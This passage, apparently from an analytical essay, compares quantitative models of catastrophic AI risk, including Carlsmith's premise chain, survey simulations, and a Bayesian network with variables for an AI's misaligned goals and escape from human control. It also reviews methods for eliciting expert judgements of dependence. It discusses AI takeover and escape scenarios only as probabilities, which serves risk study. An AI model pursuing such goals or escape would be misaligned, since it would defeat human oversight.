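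The first defence overlooks Carlsmith, who cites competition as a reason to expect both difficult alignment and failures after deployment. The second relies on too strict a test. With 42 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be significant at that level, but weaker correlations can matter when there are many pairs. If every pair of the six premises had a correlation of 0.2 on a logarithmic scale, none would normally be significant, but together they would double the variance of the logarithm of the product.

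The third defence tests the wrong links between premises. Froolow's shorter model merges disempowerment with catastrophe, and deployment with access to powerful resources. Neither merger involves alignment, the premise that accounts for most of the correlation.

In another reply, he counted the respondents who gave several answers below 10 per cent. The last column below assumes that everyone answered all six questions and that each answer had the same chance of being low, independently of the others.

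| Number of answers below 10% | Respondents | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 26 |
| One | 5 | 13 |
| Two | 2 | 2.6 |
| Three or more | 3 | 0.3 |

Low answers tend to come from the same few people. Froolow also saw some evidence of this, but not enough to change his conclusion. Even three such people matter a great deal in this method, because the simulation spreads their low answers across thousands of draws. If the simulation instead keeps each person's answers together, those people's totals are tiny and everyone else's are higher.

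The best test came from a commenter who suggested multiplying each person's own six answers and comparing the results with the simulation. Froolow did so:

| | Premises drawn separately | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Missing answers would cause a small difference even without correlation, but probably not one this large. Froolow estimated that correlation might be lowering his result by about half, and thought this acceptable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. That is a fair defence of his claim about the shape of the distribution, since a geometric mean of 2.3 per cent still suggests that many respondents' totals are low, but not of his headline figure as an estimate of risk. Keeping each person's answers together raises the simple mean from 9.6 to 17.3 per cent, from below the Future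 Fund's 15 per cent to above it. It also raised the average for Carlsmith's reviewers.

The correlation that Froolow's simulation leaves out is the tendency of the same people to be optimistic or pessimistic across all the questions. Respondents answered each question assuming the earlier premises were true, so their estimates should already include any link they saw between the events.

### Carlsmith's argument in Analytica

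In 2023 the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project published an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, built in the modelling software Analytica. The user sets a slider for each of the six premises and can compare the result with the reviewers' estimates. The user can also add what the modellers call meta-uncertainty, a spread around each probability that reflects how much the reviewers disagree.

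The modellers describe 9.15 per cent as the median among the reviewers, but it is probably the product of the median answers to each premise. It can't be the median of the reviewers' own totals, which is only 2 or 3 per cent. Multiplying the median answers gives 9.8 per cent, using the ten reviewers who gave separate numbers for the first five premises and the nine of them who also answered the sixth. A slightly different choice of reviewers could explain the gap.

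To include the spread in the reviewers' answers, the modellers fitted a logit-normal distribution to the answers for each premise, in which the log-odds follow a bell curve. They then repeatedly drew a value for each premise and multiplied the six. Half of the products were below 1 per cent, and about a tenth were above 15 per cent.

The modellers then explained why this should not reassure anyone. They gradually widened the spread around Carlsmith's own numbers, and the median total fell from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent while the mean stayed almost level. As the spread grows, most totals shrink, but a few become large enough to compensate. The probability of catastrophe is the mean, so the lower median does not mean lower risk.

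A wider spread around the average number of other civilisations in the galaxy makes zero more likely, which raises the probability that we are alone, the quantity astronomers want to know. The AI question has no equivalent of zero civilisations, because each total is itself a probability of the outcome.

The direction of the illusion also depends on how the modeller frames the argument. If survival requires six successes, a wider spread lowers the median chance of survival and makes the world look more dangerous. The modellers think analysts should treat the choice between the two framings as uncertain, because it depends on how they expect a catastrophe to happen.

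A wider spread of guesses leaves the mean unchanged only if the six guesses are independent. The modellers say the covariances are probably not zero, but their model cannot represent them. If the covariances are positive, a wider spread raises the mean. Suppose each of six premises is equally likely to have a probability of 0.42 or 0.78, averaging 0.6. If the guesses are independent, the mean product is 0.6 to the sixth power, or 4.7 per cent. If they are all high or all low, it is 11.5 per cent. The modellers are right that disagreement among reviewers does not lower the risk, but disagreement can raise the risk if the same people are pessimistic about every premise.

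A user can avoid this problem by selecting one reviewer at a time. This keeps the reviewer's six answers together, so they reflect any links between the premises that the reviewer had in mind.

It is hard to tell what those links were. Participants in a later workshop on the model observed that alignment could be difficult in several kinds of world. In some, careful developers already have aligned systems and use them for defence. In others, there have been warning shots and strong responses, or a dangerous system appears too quickly for anyone to react. Someone estimating the next premise has to weigh all of these cases by their probabilities, which means averaging over variables that the model does not contain. Two reviewers can therefore give the same number after imagining very different cases.

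Participants also wanted to split the alignment premise into two questions, how hard aligned systems are to build and how likely developers are to build misaligned ones. The original premises don't make clear that deployment decisions would depend on whether anyone detects the misalignment. A detection variable would connect the technical and institutional sides of the argument, as warning shots do in other models.

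The Analytica model accounts for human responses only in a separate part, where users can weigh Carlsmith's argument against general considerations such as the poor record of past predictions of disaster. Another is "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how far people will act on a warning. If forecasters have this bias, they overestimate P(G given T) in particular, because a hard technical problem would set off the warning. The model uses the bias to adjust confidence in the argument as a whole, so users can't specify that institutions respond better when alignment is hard than when it is easy.

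### Eleven variables and thirty numbers

The third model, also from 2022, is a Bayesian network that a specialist in modelling complex inferences posted on an online forum. The modeller thought multiplying a chain of premises hides how they are connected, and borrowed a structure from criminal law. In the model, an AI needs a motive (misaligned goals), an opportunity (escape from human control) and the means (enough power) to cause a catastrophe. Somebody must also have built it, and the result depends partly on whether they want to use it.

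Five variables have no arrows pointing to them. Their probabilities for 2070 are:

- building AGI is feasible and affordable: 65 per cent
- a viable design exists: 65 per cent
- the AI is opaque, so its users can't recognise its dangerous features: 50 per cent
- the system in which they install it is susceptible, meaning that an AI could use it to cause a catastrophe: 20 per cent
- the users are blind to how that system could go wrong: 40 per cent

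The other six variables each need a table of conditional probabilities. Logic fixes most of the rows. For example, an AI can't have misaligned goals if no viable design exists.

| Variable | Depends on | Rows | Rows that need a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goals | Design, blindness | 4 | 2 |
| Escape from control | Design, blindness | 4 | 2 |
| Enough power | Design, susceptible system | 4 | 1 |
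| Incentive to build and use it | Opacity, goals, escape, power | 16 | 16 |
| AGI built | Feasibility, design, incentive | 8 | 2 |
| Catastrophe | Goals, escape, power, AGI built, incentive | 32 | 2 |
| Total | | 68 | 25 |

The modeller had to make 30 judgements, five times as many as Carlsmith's chain needs. More than half of the conditional judgements are about incentives. The modeller regards some of the 30 as placeholders for experts to improve.

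Misaligned goals and escape from control are the clearest pair to check for dependence, because both depend directly on whether a viable design exists and whether the users are blind to the system. If a viable design exists, each has a probability of 0.8 when the users are blind to the system and 0.6 when they aren't.

| Kind of world | Probability | Misaligned goals | Escape | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
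| Viable design, blind users | 0.26 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Viable design, informed users | 0.39 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| No viable design | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All worlds | 1.00 | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.307 |

If the two were independent, the joint probability would be 0.442 × 0.442 = 0.195, so the shared parents raise it by more than half. To separate their effects, suppose that blindness made no difference and that each variable had its average probability of 0.68 whenever a viable design existed. The joint probability would then be 0.65 × 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.301. The design variable therefore accounts for 0.105 of the gap and blindness for 0.006.

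The effect of the design variable is much less interesting than its size suggests, because an AI that doesn't exist can't have bad goals or escape. Carlsmith accounts for this dependence by estimating his later premises on the assumption that someone can build the systems. Given a viable design, the joint probability is 0.472, compared with 0.462 under independence, so the dependence that blindness creates adds only about one percentage point. The common-cause identity gives the same figure, 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0096.

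### How links change the network's total

The modeller reports a 1.68 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 points, and a 6.53 per cent chance by 2100. Each estimate comes from 10,000 simulations that use a range for every input. The 2070 figure is easy to approximate by hand from the inputs' central values.

The probability that an AI has a design, an affordable build, a susceptible system, misaligned goals and the ability to escape is 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.472 = 0.040. Half the time such an AI is opaque, and the probability of an incentive to use it is 80 per cent. Otherwise users can see the danger and the probability is 1 per cent, so the average is 40.5 per cent. With the incentive, developers build the AI with probability 0.95, and it then causes a catastrophe with probability 0.95. Without the incentive, these probabilities are 0.50 and 0.10. The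 probability that such an AI is built and causes a catastrophe is therefore 0.405 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.595 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.395, and the total is 0.040 × 0.395, or 1.6 per cent. The small difference from 1.68 per cent probably comes from the ranges around the inputs.

With the formula, we can remove the links one at a time:

| Version | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Every variable treated as independent | 0.5% |
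| Links kept, except that visible danger doesn't affect the incentive | 2.4% |
| Network as built | 1.6% |

In the first row, each variable keeps its overall probability but is independent of the others. The figure is low mainly because goals, escape, power and a successful build all require a viable design, so multiplying their overall probabilities counts the chance of having no viable design four times.

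The last two rows show a negative link. Users who recognise a dangerous AI almost always decide against it, so the incentive is weaker in dangerous worlds than in safe ones. It averages 66 per cent across all worlds, but about 40 per cent when the AI has bad goals, can escape and has enough power. The negative link reduces the total by a third.

That reduction depends on the incentive falling to 1 per cent when the danger is visible. If competition kept it at 30 per cent even then, the total would be 2.1 per cent instead of 1.6. The incentive is the closest thing in the network to a judgement about governance, but it concerns the people who would build or use the AI. The network has no variable for laws, regulators or agreements between countries, so it can't be used to calculate P(G given T). The modeller mentions arms races, warning shots and government crackdowns when explaining particular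 numbers, but a user can't change one of them and see its effect on several variables at once.

The modeller also assumes that the five starting variables are independent. The next table applies the Fréchet bounds to one pair at a time, keeping each variable's probability unchanged.

| Linked pair | Most negative link | Independent, as built | Most positive link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable build and viable design | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
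| Susceptible system and blind users | 1.2% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Opaque AI and blind users | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The first pair deserves the most attention. Carlsmith gives 65 per cent to a single premise, that building the systems becomes both possible and affordable. In the network, an affordable build and a viable design each have a probability of 65 per cent, so the probability of both is only 42 per cent if they are independent. Faster progress in AI would presumably help with both, in which case the true answer is closer to the right-hand column.

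If all three pairs had the strongest possible positive link at the same time, the total would be 6.1 per cent, almost four times the network's answer. Links that strong are not credible, but the calculation shows that even in a model designed to represent dependence, the pairs without arrows between them still need to be checked.

Adding variables also doesn't automatically correct an estimate. To introduce the method, the modeller gives a feasible AGI project a 30 per cent chance and success an 80 per cent chance if it is feasible, which gives 24 per cent. Adding a variable for incentives lowers the answer to 17 per cent, and the modeller calls the first figure a systematic overestimate. But the new numbers imply that a feasible project succeeds 56 per cent of the time, since 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. An assessor who had already considered incentives when giving 80 per cent would have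 to change one of the new numbers rather than the 80 per cent. Adding the variable shows that the two sets of judgements conflict, but not which is wrong.

### Extracting networks from written arguments

*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of Meyer's thesis, estimates that building each model in the MTAIR project by hand took 200 to 400 hours of expert time. Meyer proposes automating this work with AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. It first extracts the claims and the causal relations between them, then adds the probabilities.

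Splitting the task in this way suits the problem of dependence because a reader can check the arrows before seeing any numbers. If an author writes that competition makes developers careless and governments timid, the system can draw arrows from competition to both. But each arrow requires conditional probabilities, which authors often leave out. Carlsmith, for example, never says how likely institutions would be to fail if alignment were easy. A language model asked to complete the probability table would have to supply that number itself, so the result would no longer be only Carlsmith's view.

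Conditional independence is the standard assumption in a Bayesian network, and Meyer acknowledges that critics often object to it. Meyer's chapter lists four remedies: copulas, hidden variables that influence several others, extra nodes for whatever creates a correlation, and calculating the best and worst cases. Meyer recommends starting with independence, testing where that assumption matters, and adding links only there.

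This approach limits the work, but its result depends on the test used. Varying one probability at a time won't reveal a missing link, because a link describes how two variables move together. In the eleven-variable network, an analyst could vary the probabilities of a feasible build and a viable design separately and not learn that linking them can raise the total from 1.6 to 2.4 per cent. The test has to change the joint probability of each pair while keeping their individual probabilities fixed, as in the table above. Ferson and colleagues would start from the full range instead.

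An automated system also needs to check that its numbers are consistent. The chapter illustrates the format with a catastrophe that has a probability of 0.05 overall, 0.95 if human disempowerment occurs, and 0.001 if it doesn't. Disempowerment has a probability of 0.20. The last three numbers imply that the catastrophe's overall probability is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.001 ≈ 0.19, almost four times the stated 0.05. The example may be meant only to show the notation, but a program could easily catch the error with the same check that an assessor can do with the four-cell table.

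The chapter's summary of Carlsmith has a similar problem. It gives the six premises probabilities of 0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65, which differ from those in his report. It also gives a total of about 5 per cent, but these probabilities multiply to 6.4 per cent. Reproducing such mistakes in an extraction system would create larger errors than ignoring a moderate link between two premises.

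### Recent models of AI misuse

More recent quantitative work mostly deals with narrower harms, for which there is more evidence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes scenarios in which attackers use AI. It first estimates the risk without AI, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It then estimates how each risk factor changes with an AI system's performance on tests of hacking skill, such as Cybench and BountyBench. Finally, it represents each scenario as a Bayesian network and simulates outcomes from it.

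Test performance can play the same part in these models as the race H in the model with one common cause. An AI that does better on a hacking test may make several stages of an attack easier, so an analyst who is unsure how capable the AI is should expect the stages to succeed or fail together. Unlike a race, test performance can be measured. Once evaluators have measured it, it no longer makes the stages dependent in the estimate, and any remaining dependence has to come from other arrows. For example, two stages might both depend on how alert the defenders are.

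The simulation method also matters. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites a technique that Max Henrion published in 1988 for sampling from Bayesian networks. The technique draws causes before their effects. In a model with a race, it would first draw whether the race happens, then draw T and G with the probabilities that apply in that case. T and G therefore occur together as often as the model's causal claims imply. Froolow's method has no such order, so the value drawn for one variable doesn't affect the next.

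This technique preserves dependence between events but not necessarily between experts' estimates. If experts are unsure about the conditional probabilities, the analyst has to decide whether to sample those uncertain values jointly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that a recent, highly publicised failure can influence experts too much. Such a failure could raise an expert's estimates for several variables at once, including unrelated ones. The same work recommends Bayesian networks for harms with several interacting causes, such as model flaws, user errors and environmental conditions. It also lists copulas, which it describes as flexible, for dependence between risk variables. Copulas may work better for estimates that rise and fall together, since the analyst needs only a strength of dependence and not a causal explanation.

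*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) starts from a method used in reactor safety and argues that it needs substantial changes because AI systems adapt to new contexts and are hard to inspect. It adds that traditional assessments tend to focus on technical failures, while an assessment of AI must include wider effects on society. Including those effects brings the link between T and G into the calculation, but AI analysts have no equivalent of the plant records that reactor analysts rely on.

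Using language models instead of experts to produce estimates also affects the dependence between them. The cybersecurity study compares human and language-model estimates of how much AI increases the total risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop where some participants had doubts about using language models in place of experts, since the approach is new and lacks empirical validation. Others wanted to test it, because few experts understand both AI and a particular kind of harm. According to the report, calibration against real outcomes remains unsolved, and groups of human experts disagree so much that even the human benchmark is uncertain.

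If one language model fills in every table, a bias towards optimism or pessimism could affect all the premises. The errors would then be correlated, and drawing each number separately would understate the uncertainty in the total, as it did in Froolow's survey. Asking several models and keeping each one's answers together would reveal some of this correlation, but not the part that comes from biases the models share.

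## How well people can state dependence, and what it costs to ask

Whoever supplies the numbers, each way of representing the link between T and G needs a certain number of judgements. For n yes-or-no premises, the counts are:

| Tool | Judgements needed | Two premises | Six premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet bounds | n | 2 | 6 |
| Chain of conditional probabilities | n | 2 | 6 |
| Copula with a correlation for every pair | n + n(n − 1)/2 | 3 | 21 |
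| One shared yes-or-no cause | 2n + 1 | 5 | 13 |
| Full joint table | 2ⁿ − 1 | 3 | 63 |

With two premises, a copula needs as many numbers as the full table, and a shared cause needs more because the assessor also has to describe the cause. With four or more premises, one shared cause needs fewer numbers than a copula, and the full table soon becomes impractical. The beta-factor model needs one number besides the marginals, however many premises there are.

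A chain like Carlsmith's requires the least elicitation to get an exact probability that every premise is true, provided each number really is conditional on the earlier premises.

The burden on experts depends on how complex the questions are as well as how many there are. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017) make this distinction in their systematic review, *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, separating the quantity of information that experts must supply from its complexity. To answer the sixth question in a chain, the assessor must imagine a world in which five premises are true. Each question about a shared cause has at most one condition, so answering thirteen of those may be less tiring than answering six of Carlsmith's.

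The time experts spend also depends on more than the number of probabilities they give. *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input* (Barons, Mascaro and Hanea, 2021) describes two panels that filled in complete tables of conditional probabilities. One panel gave 48 probabilities and the other 16, each with an upper and a lower limit, and both needed about two days. Convening, testing and debriefing a panel evidently takes a lot of time and effort regardless of what it is asked, so a few extra questions for experts who are already meeting may add little. But the designers of the smaller table had already simplified it so that the experts could finish in time.

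### Experiments on stating dependence

Clemen and Reilly (1999) proposed copulas as a way to reduce the number of assessments, and conceded that relying on experts to judge correlations "may appear to be a tall order". Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, tested this in two experiments. MBA students with some statistical training judged how strongly pairs of quantities move together, such as people's height and weight, or a share price and a stock index. The researchers compared six ways of asking, including these five:

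| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| What is the correlation? | Most accurate, no problem with inconsistent answers |
| How strong is the relationship, from 1 (very strong negative) to 7 (very strong positive)? | Accurate and consistent |
| If one person is taller than another, how likely is the taller one to be heavier too? | Reasonably accurate, rarely inconsistent |
| If one quantity is above its median, how likely is the other to be above its median? | Fourth of the six for accuracy, among the worst for consistency |
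| How likely are both quantities to be in the lowest part of their ranges? | Least accurate, often inconsistent |

An answer is inconsistent if no joint distribution allows it. For example, by the Fréchet bounds, the chance that both quantities fall in their lowest 30 per cent can't exceed 30 per cent. Participants also found the last two questions the hardest. Werner and colleagues add that people tend to overestimate the probability that several things all happen. This would make a direct estimate of P(T and G) too high, which is in the opposite direction to the bias that critics of long chains worry about.

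Some researchers doubt that asking for a correlation works. Werner and colleagues cite a 1982 study that concluded that even trained statisticians struggle to judge correlations from scatterplots. They attribute the good results in other studies mainly to participants who already knew statistics, and note that most tests used simple pairs such as height and weight. People judging height and weight can draw on the thousands of people they have seen, but no one has comparable experience of worlds in which AI developers failed.

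Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014) set a harder task in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*. They asked 14 participants, nine graduate students with statistical training and five researchers, to describe how sulphur dioxide emissions from five groups of power plants relate to each other and to fine-particle pollution at a site in Alabama. One of the two models came from real data. For the other, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues changed the correlations and made one of them negative. Participants received both data sets and background information a week before a half-day workshop.

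The researchers compared two formats. In the first, participants estimated in how many samples pollution would be above its median, given that emissions from one group of plants were above theirs, then two groups, and so on up to five. In the second, they stated one correlation directly and gave the others as ratios to it. Each group of seven people used one format for the real model and the other for the altered one. The table shows the average error in the correlations implied by their answers, on a scale from −1 to 1.

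| | Counting samples above the median | Correlation and ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Real model | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Altered model | 0.49 | 0.46 |

Only the 0.23 differed significantly from the rest. So the advantage of asking for correlations disappeared when the relationships no longer made physical sense, which suggests that participants were using what they knew about pollution as well as the data. The researchers found no significant difference between the formats when they compared whole sets of correlations instead of single ones.

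These are large errors. The seven correlations in the real model average about 0.35 before any conditioning, so answering "no correlation" every time would have been at least as accurate as the answers of people who counted samples. Some participants did much better, and the best one's answers for the real model were mostly within 0.1 of the true values.

Skill at judging single quantities did not predict skill at judging dependence. In one group, the participant with by far the best calibration gave some of the worst answers about dependence for both models. A standard procedure for combining experts would have given that participant all the weight. With 14 people this is only suggestive, but in AI risk, too, a forecaster's record on separate questions may be weak evidence of the quality of their P(G given T).

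Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging correlations from several experts, or from several ways of asking the same expert, improves accuracy, with diminishing returns. Morales-Nápoles and colleagues got their best result for the real model by averaging the two best participants, but they could identify those two only because they knew the true correlations. Nobody can choose assessors this way for T and G, whose true correlation is unknown. One could test assessors on linked events whose joint frequency is known, but their skill might not transfer to T and G.

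### How to ask about T and G

The experiments seem to recommend asking for a correlation, but this advice doesn't fit two yes-or-no premises well, because people could mean the correlation between the premises or the one between the hidden variables of a copula. The seven-point scale avoids the jargon but not the problem. Using the standard conversion from points to a correlation, and then a Gaussian copula, the running example gives:

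| Answer on the scale | P(G given T) | P(T and G) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 4 (no relationship) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

An assessor who ticks 6 may have no idea that they have just committed to 0.83.

The conditional probability is the better thing to ask for because it describes a situation the assessor can think about. It did badly in the MBA experiments partly because the answers were inconsistent. Werner and colleagues report that Moskowitz and Sarin had seen similar inconsistencies in 1983 and greatly improved their experts' performance by giving them a joint probability table. The four-cell table serves the same purpose for T and G.

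Another known error is to confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. If the joint probability is 0.40, P(G given T) is 0.8 but P(T given G) is 0.67. An assessor who gives the second when asked for the first would get a joint probability of 0.33. Stating the question in frequencies may help, as it does for single quantities: "Out of 100 worlds in which developers fail to make these systems safe in time, in how many do institutions fail to stop a dangerous deployment?"

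An experiment by Revie, Bedford and Walls also supports asking people to update on a supposed fact. They compared five ways of asking about the link between pairs of quantities, such as male and female life expectancy. According to Werner and colleagues, the most accurate method was to tell participants the exact value of one quantity and ask for a range for the other. This method also produced no inconsistent answers. The worst method was to ask how much learning one quantity would reduce their uncertainty about the other. Many participants then reported negative correlations or none, although all the true correlations were positive.

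If the conditional question is too hard to answer in one step, the assessor can go through the causes. Arbenz and Canestraro did this with actuaries, who had to estimate, given an extreme loss in one line of business, how likely an extreme loss in another was. The actuaries listed the events that could cause the first loss, then judged how likely each event was given that loss and how likely the second loss was given each event. They reportedly found this easy. In the worked example of a race, where T makes one 70 per cent likely, the method gives the same P(G given T) as before, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. An assessor who forgets one of the events will probably understate the dependence.

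Practitioners already prefer conditional questions. Werner and colleagues found 53 case studies in which experts had judged dependence for a risk or decision analysis. About 61 per cent used Bayesian networks, mostly with conditional probabilities or verbal scales. The documentation was often poor, and in 37 per cent of cases the published study did not report how the analysts had combined the experts' answers.

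### Asking fewer questions

If six yes-or-no conditions affect G, its table in a Bayesian network needs 64 rows of probabilities. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025) say in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* that there are usually too many of these to determine, even with some data, and review methods that fill in the table from a few judgements. Each method replaces the missing judgements with an assumption.

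With **noisy-OR**, people estimate how likely each cause is to produce the effect when it is the only one present. Suppose competition alone would make institutions fail with probability 0.5, scarce expertise with probability 0.3 and secrecy with probability 0.2. If all three are present, institutions succeed only if each cause independently fails to bring them down, which has probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28, so they fail with probability 0.72. These three estimates are enough to fill all eight rows of the conditional probability table. A "leaky" version adds a fourth estimate, the probability that causes left out of the model produce the effect. With a leak of 0.1, the probability of failure when all three causes are present rises to about 0.75.

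In exchange, the assessor has to assume that causes never reinforce or weaken one another. Noisy-OR can't represent secrecy that does harm only during a race, or an accident that prompts governments to act. Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025), in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, cite a study of three existing networks. In two of them, a generalisation of noisy-OR fitted as many as half of the tables well.

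People may find noisy-OR questions easier to answer than direct questions about conditional probabilities. Zagorecki and Druzdzel invented a task about what makes an unknown kind of rock defy gravity, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants switched three causes on and off in a simulation, watched the results, and then estimated the probabilities. Werner and colleagues report that leaky noisy-OR questions produced the most accurate answers and direct questions about conditional probabilities the least accurate. However, participants could watch each cause act alone, which people assessing AI risk cannot do.

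**Ranked nodes** suit variables with ordered states, such as low, medium and high. The expert gives each cause a weight, chooses a rule for combining the causes, and states how much uncertainty remains. The software then places a bell curve around the combined value. The method assumes that each cause shifts the result steadily in one direction. Experts have to find suitable weights by trial and error, which Blomaard and colleagues consider one of the method's main flaws.

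With **interpolation**, experts give the probabilities for the best and worst cases, and the method fills in the rows between them. *Relieving the Elicitation Burden of Bayesian Belief Networks* (Wisse et al., 2008) presents a version in which the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of causes. InterBeta, the version that Barons and colleagues tested, needs only the two extreme cases but can also use weights for each cause, each state of each cause, or each row. It assumes that the states have a natural order and that the outcomes follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

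Barons and colleagues tested interpolation by hiding most of their two panels' answers and trying to reconstruct them. In one panel, five experts estimated how many of 100 Australian households would be food-secure under different combinations of income, access to shops and availability of food. One expert gave a 28 per cent chance of high food security to households with low incomes and everything else in their favour, and 90 per cent to households with high incomes but poor food availability. Interpolation between the extremes, with all three causes weighted equally, gave 51 per cent in both cases.

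Adding a weight for each cause removed most of this error, because income could then count for more than the other causes. Further weights for each state made little difference. Blomaard and colleagues found something similar in a larger test on tables from three earlier studies. The results below are for their largest table, which covers sea ice and has 288 entries. The last column is the share of rows in which the reconstruction matched the experts on the most likely outcome.

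| Method | Numbers asked for | Average divergence from the experts' table | Same most likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst cases only | 8 | 0.23 | 71% |
| With a weight for each cause | 11 | 0.13 | 76% |
| With a weight for each state | 18 | 0.12 | 74% |
| With a weight for each row | 78 | 0.03 | 82% |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 0.35 | 57% |
| Best and worst cases plus a middle case | 12 | 1.03 | 67% |

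The three weights are clearly worth asking for, but the next seven add almost nothing. Adding the middle case made the reconstruction worse, so an extra judgement can do harm when the method is too rigid to use it properly.

Both studies make the methods look better than they are, because the researchers had a computer find the weights that best reproduced the full table instead of asking experts for them. Experts would choose less suitable weights. On the other hand, the people who filled in the full tables may have been tired by the end.

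Barons and colleagues describe a tool that drafts a table from a few answers and asks experts to correct it. Users changed little, either because they had too many tables to get through or because they had no strong feelings about the numbers. Reviewers may do the same with a network filled in by a language model, so an unedited draft is weak evidence that anyone agrees with it.

For AI risk models, the most doubtful assumption is that causes don't interact. In the eleven-variable network, the incentive to build and use an AI has four causes and takes 16 judgements, while interpolation with weights would need only six numbers. But dangerous features reduce the incentive only if users can see them, so these causes interact. A weighted average would lower the incentive even when users can't see the danger. Representing the interaction properly takes a separate judgement for each combination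 of causes, which saves nothing when the variables are yes-or-no. Analysts should therefore follow the advice of Barons and colleagues and ask experts whether particular combinations have special effects before choosing a method.

### When another judgement is worth asking for

Take again a government that will pay for a safeguard only if P(T and G) is above some threshold. Dividing the threshold by P(T) gives the value of P(G given T) at which the decision changes. In the running example:

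| Threshold | P(G given T) at which the decision changes | Does dependence affect the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | No, because the marginals rule out anything below 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | Only if it might be negative |
| 0.35 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | Only if it might be very strong |
| 0.55 | 1.10 | No, because no probability exceeds 1 |

At a threshold of 0.05, estimating dependence does not help with this decision. At 0.35, the answer is no if T and G are independent and yes if P(G given T) is 0.8. The calculation also makes the question easier, since the assessor only has to say whether P(G given T) is above or below 0.7.

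One can also calculate what a better estimate of the joint probability is worth. Suppose the catastrophe would cost 100 units, the safeguard would prevent it with certainty, and the government thinks a careful study is equally likely to put the joint probability at 0.30 or 0.40. If the safeguard costs 35 units, the expected cost without the study is 35 whether or not the government buys the safeguard. With the study, the government would go without the safeguard if the probability were 0.30, at an expected cost of 30, and buy it for 35 if the probability were 0.40. The average is 32.5, so the study is worth up to 2.5 units. If the safeguard costs 32 units, the study is worth only 1, and if it costs 30 or less, the study is worth nothing because the government would buy the safeguard in either case.

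These figures assume that the study gives the right answer. If the true P(G given T) is 0.8, an estimate has to fall between 0.6 and 1 to be closer to the truth than assuming independence. In a Gaussian copula, 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of 0.61. An assessor who stated a correlation of 0.21, an error of about the average size in the Alabama experiment, would get a joint probability of 0.33. This is slightly closer to the true 0.40 than the 0.30 from simple multiplication. An equal error in the other direction would give 0.50, which is as far from 0.40 as 0.30 is. A careless question about dependence may therefore be no better than assuming independence.

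The marginals are usually a larger source of disagreement than the dependence between them. Even without the lowest answer, Carlsmith's reviewers gave estimates for the difficulty of alignment from 15 to 80 per cent. If we use those figures for P(T) and keep P(G given T) at 0.6, the joint probability ranges from 0.09 to 0.48. Moving P(G given T) from 0.6 to 0.8 in the running example raises it only from 0.30 to 0.40. Experts disagree just as widely about more familiar subjects. The food panel's five estimates of the share of households with moderate incomes and otherwise good conditions that would be highly food-secure ranged from 20 to 85 per cent.

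Assessors have reason to ask about dependence as well as the marginals. The value of a question depends on how much the answer could improve the estimate, and disagreement about the marginals has been hard to reduce. The eight-week collaboration between people worried about AI and sceptics barely moved the typical estimate on either side. The surveys don't ask how likely institutions are to fail if alignment turns out to be easy, which would take each respondent a few minutes to answer. That question is worth asking every time, but more work on dependence makes sense only if the first answers fall near a threshold.

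There is more reason to ask about dependence when the marginals are low. For a sceptic who gives T and G 10 per cent each, raising P(G given T) to 0.4 has the same effect on the joint probability as doubling both marginals under independence. If the decision threshold is a joint probability of 0.02, the decision changes when P(G given T) reaches 0.2, only twice the marginal.

### Causes that somebody could act on

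The main reason to model a cause of dependence is to work out what a government could do about the failures, and that reason can still hold when a threshold test shows that dependence makes no difference to one decision. A conditional probability describes only how often the two failures would occur together. Adding a node for a race between developers makes it possible to estimate what would happen if a treaty made the race less likely.

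In the worked example of a race, P(H) is 0.5, and a race raises T from 0.3 to 0.7 and G from 0.4 to 0.8, for a joint probability of 0.34. Compare two policies that each reduce P(T) from 0.5 to 0.4:

| Policy | P(T) | P(G) | P(T and G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| More safety research, which lowers T by 0.1 with or without a race | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| A treaty that halves the chance of a race | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

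The treaty does nearly twice as much good because it also helps institutions. An analyst who had only P(T) and P(G given T) would see the same improvement in T from both policies. If the analyst kept P(G given T) at its original 0.68, the joint probability would be 0.27 under both policies. A copula has the same limitation because it has no input for the treaty, so the analyst would have to work out the treaty's effect on each marginal separately and then judge whether the old correlation still applied.

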